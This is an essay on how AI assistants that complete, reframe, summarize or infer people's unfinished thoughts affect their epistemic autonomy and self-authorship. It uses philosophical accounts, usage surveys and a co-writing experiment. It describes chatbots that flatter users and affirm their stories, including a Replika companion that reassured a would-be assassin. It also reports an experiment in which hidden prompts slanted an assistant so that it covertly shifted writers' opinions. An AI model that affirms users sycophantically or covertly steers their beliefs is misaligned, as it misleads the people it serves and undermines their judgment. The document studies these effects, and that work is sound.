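# How AI assistants that complete, reframe or infer people's thoughts affect their epistemic autonomy

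## What assistants do to unfinished thoughts, and what would count as harm

An AI assistant is a program that responds to requests in ordinary language. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. They are now built into email programs, phones and journaling apps, and much of the text they handle is unfinished, such as half a sentence or an account of a bad day that breaks off before the point. Epistemic autonomy means governing one's beliefs by one's own evaluation of reasons. Assistants might weaken it by supplying thoughts that people would otherwise work out for themselves, or strengthen it by helping them think. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers from the field of human-computer interaction, groups the risks that researchers describe under agency and autonomy, identity and authorship,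 relationships, and meaning-making. A program that finishes somebody's sentence most directly puts their autonomy and authorship at risk.

### Four operations

A completion is text that an assistant offers to continue what a person has begun to write. Gmail's Smart Compose, for example, suggests words as the user types. According to Google's help page *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, Gmail offers these suggestions by default, but only if the user has "smart features" turned on.

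Reframing means rewording a person's account of an experience to give it a different interpretation. Therapists who practice cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) teach patients to do this for themselves by writing down a bleak thought and testing it against the facts. Clarity, a self-help journal for phones, offers CBT exercises for reframing thoughts, along with a chatbot and what its maker describes on the App Store as "AI-driven questions and analysis". An app can therefore prompt a user to find another interpretation of an event, or supply one.

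Summarizing replaces a long text with a short one, as when Gmail condenses dozens of replies in an email thread into a few key points. A reader who reads only the summary also adopts its selection of what mattered.

Intent inference is an assistant's guess, from incomplete evidence, at what a person wants or means. *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google's announcement of its 2026 email features, describes an AI Inbox that identifies the correspondents who matter most to a user from evidence such as how often the user emails them and what relationships can be inferred from the messages. The announcement also gives an example that combines inference with drafting. An aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering, and Gmail drafts a reply in the user's style, which requires guessing whether the user wants cake.

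### How widely people use them

*From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT at more than one billion and lists writing, practical guidance and information-seeking among the leading uses. American surveys give the best detail but disagree about the total. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that about half used chatbots at all. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), based on a survey of 1,505 adults for Elon University in May, found that 65% had used a language model in the past week. Differences in wording and sampling probably account for much of that gap, since three months of growth can hardly explain it.

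Large minorities of people use AI for writing and personal matters. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adult citizens, 30% had used AI to summarize text, 25% to get advice on a personal matter and 24% to draft or proofread. Among those who used it for writing, 45% had asked it to reword sentences, and 14% had sent, without editing them, whole documents or messages that it wrote. Pew Research Center's chart *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that one in ten adults in the Pew survey, and one in five of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support. Polls rarely cover reframing itself. The closest figure is from Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* (2026), a December 2025 survey in which 12% of adults had used AI for coping strategies "like reframing techniques or breathing prompts".

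These polls probably undercount the use of completion, since a person who accepts a suggested phrase in an email may not think of it as using AI. They also provide little evidence about effects. Of the language model users whom Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the programs for answers instead of thinking for themselves. But 42% said AI use had improved their critical thinking, and 8% said it had worsened it. These are self-reports, and people whose judgment an assistant had bypassed might not know it.

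### Why a likely continuation may be the wrong one

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text and repeats. The model learned these probabilities by predicting the next token across a huge body of writing, nearly all of it by people other than the user. Developers then usually adjust the model so that its answers score well with human or automated raters.

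Suppose the text so far is "I keep letting people down because". People in very different situations write those words: someone with too much work, someone with depression, someone who makes promises too easily. If *s* stands for the writer's situation, a good predictor's estimate amounts to an average over all of them:

P(continuation | text) = Σₛ P(continuation | text, *s*) × P(*s* | text)

The last term is how common each situation is among people who write that text. The model does not actually compute this sum, but the formula shows what information it can use. A continuation that suits the most common situations gets a high probability, but it can be completely wrong for the person typing.

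More information about the writer narrows the range of situations. Smart Compose can tailor its suggestions to the way a user normally writes. If the user switches this off, they get what Google calls "generic suggestions". Google told Fortune (2026) that the AI in its newer Gmail tools analyzes a user's past emails for writing style and also for "what's going on in your life". This should improve its guesses, but old emails record what the person used to think, so they are least useful when the person is changing their mind.

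In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) points out that people do not simply report stories about themselves that they have already formed, but often form them as they write or talk. If so, there may be no finished thought for the assistant to guess. A suggestion that appears while someone pauses can help determine what the thought becomes, and better prediction does not remove this difficulty.

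### What a person can lose

Epistemic autonomy comes in degrees and is compatible with trusting others. A patient who cannot check a diagnosis still has some epistemic autonomy if she has reason to think the doctor is competent and would notice signs of incompetence. Self-authorship is broader and means having a decisive part in forming the values, commitments and story one lives by. Someone may have plenty of epistemic autonomy about elections and tax policy, because she reasons carefully about them, and still live by a plan her parents made for her.

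Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work of a task. The term is neutral. Whether offloading matters depends on the task. With a question like "why do I let people down?", unlike with long division, working out the answer may be a large part of what the person needs.

Osler distinguishes three things that tend to be lumped together as "knowing oneself". Self-knowledge is having true beliefs about what one feels, wants or did. Self-understanding is how a person interprets such facts. A self-narrative is the story a person tells about who they are and who they are becoming. The three influence each other, since a story needs facts and also steers attention toward some facts and away from others. In Osler's example, she tells a chatbot about a difficult day at work, and it replies that she was brave to have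 an uncomfortable conversation. The reply may contain nothing false, but it offers her a way of judging the day that she might not have reached alone. If she goes on to think of herself as a brave person, her self-narrative has changed too.

The distinction matters for reading the evidence because studies measure different things. An experiment on opinions about the death penalty measures what people believe about public policy, not their self-knowledge, self-understanding or self-narrative. A result about one of these may not hold for the others.

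### One sentence, four treatments

An invented case makes the operations easier to compare. Ruth, a freelance editor, has just delivered a manuscript four days late. In the past year she has taken on sixteen jobs and delivered two late, both times because she agreed to a date without checking her calendar. That evening she opens a notes app, types "I keep letting people down because", and stops. Left alone for another minute, she would have written "I say yes before I check whether I can."

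**Completion.** The app suggests "I'm bad at managing my time", and she accepts it with one keystroke. The phrase is plausible and close to the truth, but the problem was what she had promised, not how she works.

**Reframing.** She pastes the fragment into a chatbot, which replies that she hasn't let anyone down; she was late because she has high standards. This is kinder than what she wrote, but it is wrong. With access to her job records, the chatbot could have offered a better reframing by pointing out that two late jobs out of sixteen is hardly "keep letting people down". That would have corrected her factual error and left her to work out the cause herself.

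**Summarizing.** The assistant condenses a month of Ruth's notes into "Ruth struggles with chronic lateness," a line it will use in later conversations. This summary turns her unfinished question into a finding and omits the fourteen jobs that went well, because she never wrote about them.

**Intent inference.** The assistant guesses that she wants to make amends and drafts an email to the client with an apology and a discount, which she sends. The guess may be right about what she wants tonight, but sending the email settles in practice how serious the lapse was before she has finished her sentence.

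### When a change is a harm

All four treatments influence Ruth, and influence by itself is no harm. Her sister finishes her sentences too. People get most of their ideas about themselves with help from others, and a standard that objected to every such influence would also object to teaching and to most friendships. The test used from here on is narrower. An assistant has harmed someone in the relevant sense only if all three of these hold:

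1. The person's view changed. The comparison is with what she would have thought without the assistant, so a thought that she never got round to having can count.
2. The change escaped her own evaluation. She did not weigh the new view against what she knows, and had no good grounds for trusting its source on this subject.
3. She ends up worse off as a knower, or she would disown the result. Being worse off can mean holding a false belief, being surer than she has reason to be, or having become less able to find out. Disowning means that she would reject the view on learning how she came by it.

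The last condition has two alternatives because facts settle only some questions about oneself. Ruth's records show how many of her jobs were late, but not whether she should describe the year as one of overcommitment or as one in which her business was getting established. On a question like that, if she rejects a description after careful thought, her rejection is often the best available sign that something went wrong.

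In the completion example, if Ruth reads "I'm bad at managing my time", thinks back over both late jobs and agrees, she is mistaken. But she reached that conclusion using her own judgment, so it is not a harm under the test. If she instead accepts the phrase because it is there, remembers it next week as her own conclusion, buys a planner and keeps saying yes to everyone, all three conditions for harm are met.

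The accurate reframing can leave Ruth better off and still reduce her autonomy. Suppose she accepts "two out of sixteen" without checking, from a chatbot whose reliability she has never considered. She now has a true belief and feels better for it. But she would have accepted "nine out of sixteen" just as readily, so her judgment played no part in getting it right. By the test, this is not a harm, provided she would stand by the belief on learning where it came from. It is still a loss of autonomy, and it could become a harm if accepting claims this way became a habit and left her worse at judging them.

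The test requires strong evidence. Google's figure, reported by Fortune, that 70% of business users of its drafting tool took the suggestion shows that people accept the text, but not that their views changed. Records of real conversations have the same limitation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of sampled conversations with the company's assistant sought personal guidance, and that transcripts cannot reveal whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Finding that out requires a comparison with people who had no assistant, or a different one. Experimenters have made such comparisons for opinions on public issues, and biased completions shifted what people said they believed, mostly without their noticing, as Scientific American reported in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Whether a person ended up worse off is harder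 to establish. It requires either a fact to check the new view against or a later conversation in which the person, now knowing where the view came from, says whether to keep it.

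## Philosophical arguments about when a thought or a life story is one's own

The test for harm depends on whether a person evaluates a new view for herself and whether she would stand by it on learning where it came from. Philosophers developed these two criteria before language models existed, while arguing about addiction, brainwashing and self-deception, and they still disagree about which one makes a thought a person's own. An accepted completion is useful for comparing them because nobody forces it on the writer, but she did not think of it.

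### Siding with a thought

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other animals in having wants about their own wants. He compared three drug addicts. The first hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. The craving is in him, but he has sided against it, so he can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The second never considers which of his desires he should act on. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt held that this willing addict takes the drug freely, even though he could not have stopped.

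On this view, a desire is one's own if one endorses it, wherever it came from. Frankfurt was writing about desires and action, but the idea also applies to beliefs about oneself. Ruth, the editor whose notes app finished "I keep letting people down because" with "I'm bad at managing my time", owns that thought if she notices that she holds it and endorses it. Tapping the suggestion is not enough, since she may only be accepting a sentence for her notes. It is probably enough if she tells her sister a week later, "that's just what I'm like".

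A person can side with a thought without much reflection, though. Frankfurt allowed that people may form their higher-order wants capriciously, with no serious attention to what is at stake. The app can also supply the approval along with the thought. Suppose it follows its first suggestion with "and I need to be honest with myself about that", and Ruth accepts this too. Both the belief and her approval of it then came from the app. Frankfurt answered worries about endless levels of approval by arguing that a decisive commitment ends the series, because the person has decided that no further question needs asking. But someone can be decisive about a thought because of the way it reached her, and this possibility led other philosophers to look at how attitudes form.

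### How the thought got there

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann has made herself into an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Beth is just as able but cares about other things too. Their dean wants Beth to work as hard as Ann and hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth then reflects on her new devotion to work and fully approves of it. Mele thought that Beth's values are plainly less her own than Ann's are, because the two women acquired them differently. In his view, endorsing a value now is not enough to make it one's own.

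*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) sets out John Christman's historical test for desires. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, such as hypnosis, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. In his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) admitted that his focus on desires had been narrow. This matters for AI assistants because their completions mostly supply beliefs and descriptions. In later work, Christman asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from a trait after reflecting on how she came by it. Alienation is a stronger reaction than lack of enthusiasm, so fewer influences count as undermining autonomy.

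Whether Ruth would have resisted depends on how she understands the process. If someone tells her that the app suggested the phrase, she may shrug, as she would about a line she half remembered from a magazine. She may well object if she hears that the phrase is a likely ending for anybody who starts a sentence that way, and that the program had never seen her calendar. Both descriptions are accurate, so Christman's question has no definite answer until we specify how much of the process she has to understand. Few people who use writing assistants understand much of it.

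Mele's own standard is more lenient toward completions. He was concerned with values that people cannot readily shed and that they acquire in ways that bypass their capacity to control their mental lives. Ruth could have ignored the suggestion, and an hour spent checking her calendar would probably rid her of the belief. A single completion is therefore very different from what happened to Beth, though hundreds of completions favoring the same view over several years might come closer.

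A historical test must also allow for influences that people choose. The paper *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who lacks motivation at his job and puts himself through conditioning to acquire it. His new desire to work seems authentic, although the same techniques would produce an alien desire in an unwilling person. Someone who sets up an app to interrupt her gloomiest sentences with milder ones resembles Hansel, provided she knows what she has set up.

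Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply the historical approach to AI that supports decisions. They propose that, at minimum, a person must be able to become aware that her values have shifted, because otherwise she cannot judge whether the shift fits her central commitments. They also give a reason to worry more about changed values than about lost skills. A skill can sometimes return once the person stops using the tool. Changed values are harder to detect, and the newer values compete with the older ones when she tries to go back.

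### Making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran observes that a person asked whether she believes it will rain normally looks at the sky rather than searching her memory for a belief about rain. The question about her mind is "transparent" to a question about the world, and she answers it by considering reasons. For Moran, her statement of what she believes has a special authority because she is making up her mind as well as reporting it.

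People sometimes learn about their attitudes from evidence instead. A patient in psychoanalysis may accept, on good evidence, that she is angry at a dead parent for abandoning her. Yet when she thinks about the death, she finds nothing to be angry about. She knows about her anger much as she might know about a stranger's, and Moran describes her as estranged from it. An assistant's summary of Ruth's notes could put Ruth in a similar position. After reading "Ruth struggles with chronic lateness", she might believe that she thinks of herself as unreliable, because her notes seem to show it, without having asked whether she *is* unreliable.

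On this approach, the completion becomes Ruth's own if her belief in it responds to reasons, no matter who thought of the sentence first. She need not have reasoned before accepting it, as long as she treats the sixteen jobs in her records as evidence and would change her mind if they supported a different conclusion.

Moran's account has limits. People don't find out whether they have a headache by considering reasons for having one, and Ruth has to look up how many jobs she delivered late. Why she was late is partly a causal question, and her sister or her calendar may be a better source on it than she is. Considering reasons settles what she believes about the cause, but that belief can still be false.

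The following versions of Ruth's evening separate the three approaches. The middle column uses Christman's test rather than Mele's.

| What Ruth does | Endorsement (Frankfurt) | History (Christman) | Reasons (Moran) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the phrase unread, later says "that's me", but would object if she knew how the app chose it | Hers | Not hers | Not hers |
| Checks the phrase against both late jobs, agrees, and does not mind where it came from | Hers | Hers | Hers |
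| Checks it and finds it convincing, but would have stopped the app from suggesting it | Hers, if she sides with it | Not hers | Hers |
| Asks a chatbot for kinder sentences and rereads them daily until they feel true | Hers | Hers | Not hers |

In the third case, Moran's approach gives the better answer about belief. Good evidence is still good when an unwelcome source points to it, and Ruth would be foolish to drop a well-supported conclusion out of annoyance with a program. The fourth case shows a weakness of the historical test. Hansel can reasonably condition himself to *want* to work because a want is not true or false, but Ruth's kinder sentences could be false even though she consented to the method.

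Responding to reasons matters most for epistemic autonomy, which is why Ruth is required to evaluate a new view. Endorsement and history matter more for self-authorship. When Ruth's records don't settle which of two descriptions of her year is right, it matters more that she can still accept the one she adopts once she knows how she came to it.

### Being part author

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described the autonomous person as part author of his or her own life. People are only part authors because nobody chooses their parents, their first language or the occupations that exist where they live. For Raz, autonomy depends on whether people shape their lives to some degree through successive decisions. To do this they need suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

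A completion leaves Ruth's range of options intact, since she can still type anything, but accepting the suggested sentence takes a keystroke while writing any other takes a minute's thought. Its effect on her independence is harder to assess. Raz argued that manipulation, unlike coercion, distorts how people reach decisions or form preferences without interfering with their options. An app would fit that description if it favored self-critical endings because they sold time-management courses. If it offered the same ending because it was common, it would not be manipulating anyone in the ordinary sense, though Ruth might end up with the same belief.

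Raz's account also explains why accepting a single phrase seldom matters much to self-authorship, since people become authors of their lives through many choices. Ruth loses little if she adopts the app's explanation on Tuesday and replaces it with a better one on Thursday. But if she spends ten years organizing her work around a fault she does not have, the phrase will have shaped her life more than she would have wanted.

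Epistemic autonomy is also a matter of degree. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, suggest that it consists of four typical features that a person can have to different degrees: working things out oneself, trusting others for good reasons, forming beliefs in ways that do not bypass one's own competences, and believing conscientiously. Someone can be weak in one of these and strong in the others.

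Bracker and van Woudenberg's main example is Agnes, who uses Grammarly, a program that corrects and rewords text, at nine years old and as a professional editor. She has minimal autonomy as a child, when she has to accept the program's changes, but keeps a high degree as an editor because she can recognize a bad correction. They also warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent.

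Ruth edits for a living, so by this standard she loses little by letting a program move her commas. But her professional skill does not help her explain her own lateness, and she has no style guide to consult about it. People also readily assume that they are experts on their own behavior. Within a single sentence, she may be in the adult Agnes's position at first and then in the nine-year-old's.

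A person need not work everything out alone. Bracker and van Woudenberg begin with Kant's call to use one's own reason, but they reject both an extreme and a weak form of "epistemic egoism", the ideal of relying on oneself rather than on others. In the extreme form, the fact that somebody else believes something is never a reason to believe it, so a person who followed it could not know her own date of birth. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski also objects that the position is hard to hold consistently. People trust their own eyes and memory before they have any proof that these are reliable. Other people have eyes and memories of the same kind, so anyone who trusts her own faculties already has some reason to trust theirs.

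Extreme self-reliance is an especially poor ideal for self-knowledge. Ruth's sister has watched her say yes to things for thirty years. If Ruth refused to hear what her sister has seen, she would be more independent but know less about herself. Some dependence also increases a person's overall control. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who loses some ability to write code alone but produces better code with an assistant. They think this may not be a problem at all, and they consider losing control over one's values much more serious than losing such a skill.

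### Words that change the feeling

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that when people put into words something they have felt only vaguely, the words partly shape what they go on to feel. Describing a feeling or motive can therefore change it, whereas calling a table brown doesn't change the table. On this view, a phrase may partly shape Ruth's state of mind, which so far has been treated as something fixed that a phrase describes well or badly.

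Taylor described a man who struggles with overeating and sees it as a matter of dignity and degradation. Someone persuades him that it is really about cholesterol, fitness and a longer life. He still wants to stop eating cream cake, but his motive has changed. His old shame disappears or turns into something else, and resisting the cake no longer proves anything about what kind of man he is. Carrigan (2024), in *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it*, reproduces a similar passage from Taylor's late book *Cosmic Connections*. In it, Taylor imagines discovering that another person's act angered him because it made his own inaction look bad, and not out of moral indignation as he had thought. Once he sees this, his anger changes or becomes conflicted.

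In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor calls man a "self-interpreting animal", meaning that how people interpret their experiences partly makes up what those experiences mean to them. He still holds that some interpretations are more truthful than others and that some are self-deceiving. The difficulty is that even a mistaken interpretation affects what the experience means to the person.

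Whoever supplies the words for a feeling may therefore change the feeling as well as its description. Suppose that Ruth feels a vague dread when she stops typing, and the app suggests "I'm bad at managing my time." That sentence could turn the dread into shame about being incompetent. "I say yes before I check whether I can" could instead turn it into something closer to annoyance, and it points to a remedy. If she accepts the app's version and examines her feelings the next morning, she may find shame and take it as confirmation that the app was right.

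This is a serious problem for Frankfurt's approach, because the suggestion may have changed the feelings Ruth relies on to decide whether to side with it. Reasons outside her are safer, since her job records stay the same however she feels about them. The hardest cases are questions that no such records can settle, such as whether she was hurt or merely embarrassed by what a client said.

Taylor's claim rests on examples that readers recognize from their own lives, but these do not establish how often words change feelings or how long the change lasts. Some feelings persist however people describe them, as a fear of flying can. Experiments are needed to determine whether an AI's rewording of people's troubles changes what they feel or only what they say.

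Taylor also observed that it is easiest to adopt the phrases already going around in one's society and to live within them without examining them much. A program that suggests likely continuations makes this even easier.

### Who tells the story

A self-narrative is made of many such descriptions, and other people contribute to it. The philosopher Eleanor Byrne introduced the term "narrative deference" in 2025 for an extreme form of this, in which someone gives another person more authority than she gives herself over the telling of an experience central to her life story. Asking an old classmate what year they both graduated does not count.

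In one of Byrne's cases, a young man remembers little of being assaulted by his father as a small child. He asks his mother what happened and how she thinks it affected him, and he adopts her account. In another, a woman who has seizures relies on her partner to tell her how she behaves beforehand and to make sense of what she feels before, during and after them. Both people have good reason to defer, because the other person was there and remembers. These accounts may also give order to experiences that had seemed alien.

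The deference can still be harmful. The mother may blame her son's temper on his father's bad influence, an explanation shaped by what she went through, and the son may then never look for another. Deference also doesn't require much general trust in the other person. On Byrne's account, it depends on how much someone trusts the other's version of a particular matter compared with their own. A person with very little confidence in her own memory may defer to someone she otherwise distrusts, or accept a false story because rejecting it would mean losing the relationship.

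Regina Fabry's account of "narrative gaslighting" covers deliberate attacks on that confidence. The gaslighter may dispute the victim's memories, her ability to connect and interpret events, or her grasp of a concept such as sexual assault. These attacks often occur together and continue over a long period. In one case Fabry discusses, a woman called the police after her boyfriend assaulted her. In front of the officer, he told her in a concerned voice that she knew he had not done it and asked whether she was blanking out.

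Philosophers disagree about what kind of wrong gaslighting is. Spear (2020) notes in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* that it looks like a paradigm of what Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, which wrongs a person "specifically in her capacity as a knower". But Kate Abramson, whose analysis Spear considers the most thorough, largely rejects the idea that gaslighting has crucial epistemic dimensions.

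Osler applies both concepts to technology. Photo apps assemble old pictures into short films with sentimental music. If someone has left an abusive relationship and her phone shows her pictures of the couple smiling on holiday, she may start to doubt her own memory of the relationship. Osler describes this as a form of environmental narrative gaslighting. The term describes the effect on her better than it describes the wrong done to her, because Fabry's gaslighter intends to undermine the victim and a photo app does not intend to undermine anyone. The app's maker may be careless, but carelessness is a different wrong and needs a different remedy.

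Narrative deference applies more easily to chatbots, because it depends on the attitude of the person who defers. Osler points out that a chatbot cannot replace a witness to events its user has forgotten, but people may still defer to its interpretations because they experience it both as something like another person and as an impartial machine. Osler considers this impartiality an illusion, because chatbots learned from text full of social prejudice. A user from a marginalized group may find that the chatbot's version of their story keeps returning to what the majority considers normal.

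Chatbots with long memories weaken the limit that Osler mentions, since they can now narrate what the user once told them. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a doctor in Melbourne, describes a summary of his year that ChatGPT drew from 909 conversations. It identified three recurring themes, and he found it uncomfortably accurate. It bothered him that he had accepted it "without question", as if it were a considered verdict. This is one anecdote, and the fact that he noticed what he had done is a good sign for his autonomy. But it does show that a person can defer to a chatbot even on a subject he remembers well.

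Osler also has the opposite worry, that the narrator can have too much control. Developers design chatbots to be accommodating, so users can get agreement with almost any story by choosing what to disclose and how to ask. A compliant chatbot probably will not question a claim such as "I've always been the quiet one", as a sister might. Osler's most extreme example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in 2021 at Windsor, where he had gone to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his companion chatbot on Replika had reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed psychosis. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, an analysis of chatbot dialogues, calls the general pattern "affirmative narration". The chatbot appears as an intelligent and reliable character, fits the user's account to a culturally familiar plot, and may use that plot to isolate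 as well as affirm the user.

A user can have both too little and too much control in the same conversation. If Ruth complains that her clients are unreasonable, an accommodating chatbot may agree and add that she is "a people-pleaser surrounded by takers". The chatbot chose the words for a conclusion that Ruth steered it towards. She then treats its agreement as a second opinion, though her complaint was the only evidence it had.

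### Life stories are always shared

Many philosophers deny that people normally write their life stories alone, which these worries may seem to assume. Westlund (2023), in *Authors, narrators, and autonomous agents*, argues that people construct themselves as authors, and take responsibility for the result, by interpreting themselves through narrative, but that this is not simply individual narration. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, go further and describe the self as a continuous process that takes shape through relationships, languages, institutions and tools, so that preferences arise from these exchanges and do not precede them. If they are right, outside influences had already shaped Ruth's self before she used the app.

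This reply defeats the demand that a story be entirely one's own work, which neither Christman nor Moran makes. All selves depend on relationships, but some relationships are better for them than others. A child's sense of who she is depends on her parents, so it matters whether they belittle her. In separate work on what she calls "narrative railroading", Osler examines how people and environments can constrain the stories available to someone. Westlund's point about responsibility is more useful in practice. It suggests considering whether the person can still question her story and answer for it, however many people helped her tell it.

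### Tools as parts of a mind

Another reply treats the assistant as part of the person who uses it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he already had a belief about the address before he looked, and the notebook was part of that belief. On this view, if Ruth's notes app is part of her mind in the same way, its suggestions might be no less her own than ideas that occur to her unprompted.

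The details of the example count against that conclusion. Otto always has his notebook with him, can use it easily and automatically trusts what it contains. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past and wrote it down for that reason, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this past acceptance is necessary. By these criteria, Ruth's earlier notes might count as part of her mind. A completion she has never seen before is more like an entry a stranger wrote in the notebook, because she has not previously accepted it.

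Otto trusts his notebook automatically, which helps make it part of his mind but also worries defenders of epistemic autonomy. If he checked every entry, the notebook would be an ordinary reference book. So the less Ruth examines an app, the more fully it could become part of her mind. Osler discusses Robert Clowes's updated version of the example, in which "Cloud-Otto" keeps a list of his favorite places in New York in an app. The company changes its subscription plans, and the free version replaces his list with popular tourist spots without telling him. If the app is part of Otto's mind, the company has altered his mind. Clark and Chalmers saw this implication and suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

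In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that fear of AI often rests on the mistaken view that the mind ends at the skull. One of his examples is the board game Go, where human players became more inventive after programs surpassed them. But he also thinks that people will need to get better at judging which tools to trust and when. Schiller and colleagues cite an older dispute from Plato's *Phaedrus*. King Thamus rejects writing because he thinks people will come to depend on it instead of remembering, though few people today would give up writing to regain the memory they lost to it.

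External records can also protect a person's own view of her life. Osler cites the philosopher Anna Bortolan's suggestion that stored memories can support someone during depression. When she cannot believe that earlier episodes passed, a mood diary might remind her that they did. The diary gives her access to her own earlier judgment while depression temporarily distorts her view. Osler cautions that the same diary could make it harder for someone who has recovered to stop thinking of herself as a depressed person.

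### Learning the name for a wrong

The most persuasive defense of outside help comes from cases where a phrase names something the person could not put into words. Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), tells the story of Carmita Wood, who worked in an office at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor there repeatedly groped her and pressed himself on her. The strain made her ill, and she eventually quit. The application form for unemployment benefits required a reason for leaving. She had no accepted term for what had happened, so she wrote that it was personal, and the authorities turned her down. Wood then met other women and found that they had had similar experiences. They decided to speak out, considered several names for what had happened to them, and settled on "sexual harassment".

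Fricker calls Wood's earlier situation a hermeneutical injustice because a gap in shared concepts put her at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of her own experience. Learning a name for what she had endured let her see it as a recognizable wrong, without replacing her view with someone else's. Fricker's other example is Wendy Sanford, who blamed herself for her misery after her son was born until she heard a group of women discuss postpartum depression.

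Taylor's and Fricker's views are compatible here. The new concept probably changed how these women felt, perhaps from shame to anger, and the new feeling fitted the facts better. A phrase that reveals something also tends to explain more than one that merely sounds right. "Sexual harassment" let Wood connect episodes that she could not connect before, and it matched other women's independent experience. "I'm bad at managing my time" does badly by that standard because it doesn't explain the fourteen jobs Ruth delivered on schedule.

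An assistant could give someone a name for her experience, as the women's group did for Sanford. Someone who describes a partner who controls her money and reads her messages may learn from a chatbot that other people call this coercive control, and withholding the term out of respect for her autonomy would not help her. An assistant is less likely to do what the group did for Wood, whose experience had no name yet. A model trained on the office correspondence and newspapers of 1974 would probably have continued her sentence with common phrases of the time, such as "flirting" or "a personality clash". When an assistant completes a thought with the most likely phrase, it may give a person whose experience has no name a familiar description that hides it.

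### Friends, therapists, novels and assistants

Friends finish each other's sentences, therapists reword their clients' troubles, and many readers have found words for their own marriages in novels. If these influences are acceptable, anyone who objects to similar influence from AI assistants has to explain how it differs.

A friend can draw on her own life when she disagrees. Ruth's sister remembers promises that Ruth has forgotten, and Ruth may have made a few of them to her. Schiller and colleagues make a related point about assistants that act for a user. A human helper has a position of her own, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to the user's context. It may have read more of Ruth's email than her sister has, but most of that email still gives Ruth's side. A friend's independence has drawbacks, since she can be jealous, or wrong in ways that serve her interests. Still, Ruth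 usually knows what her sister's interests are and can allow for them.

Therapists have less shared history with the people they help, and they may be just as persuasive as a chatbot. But they have training, professional duties and, in most approaches, the aim that the patient should eventually manage without them. Buijsman and colleagues doubt that mental health chatbots reproduce this relationship. The chatbots are presented as constant companions, yet users are expected to be self-sufficient. The comparison depends on the particular program and therapist. A well-designed program could narrow the gap by asking Ruth what evidence she has before offering an interpretation, and a bad therapist may impose a theory on every patient.

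If Ruth recognizes herself in a novel about a woman who cannot refuse anyone, she has matched the story to her life herself, because the novelist has never heard of her. She can also ignore the parts that do not fit. An assistant does the matching for her, which makes its suggestions more useful when they are right but removes a step at which she might have noticed that they were wrong.

Completion also differs from other suggestions in being written in the first person. Ruth's sister would say "*you're* bad at managing your time", a therapist might put it as a question, and a novelist would write about somebody else. To take any of these as a description of herself, Ruth has to turn it into a sentence beginning with "I", which gives her a chance to object. The app's suggestion continues a sentence she began, so the "I" is already there, and once she accepts it, nothing in her notes marks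 where her own words stopped. Chatbots that reframe a problem usually keep the "you". A notes app could also address Ruth as "you" by showing "Is it about managing your time?" in the margin, which would give her the same idea and leave her to write the answer.

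## Controlled experiments on what writers say and believe

Writers may accept a completion without agreeing with it. To test whether completions also change opinions, researchers randomly assign people to write with or without them, then ask everyone for their opinion. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, so a clear difference in their average answers afterward is an effect of the completions, called an attitude shift. These experiments concern public issues, so they bear only indirectly on how people understand themselves.

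### An assistant that takes sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. When a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation, which appeared letter by letter in grey. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing.

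The researchers slanted the assistant with hidden instructions. Before sending a writer's text to the model, the program added a line asking it to explain why social media is good for society or, for half of the assisted writers, why it is bad. In early trials, the model still followed writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the program also inserted a reminder just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters later judged that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions took the intended side.

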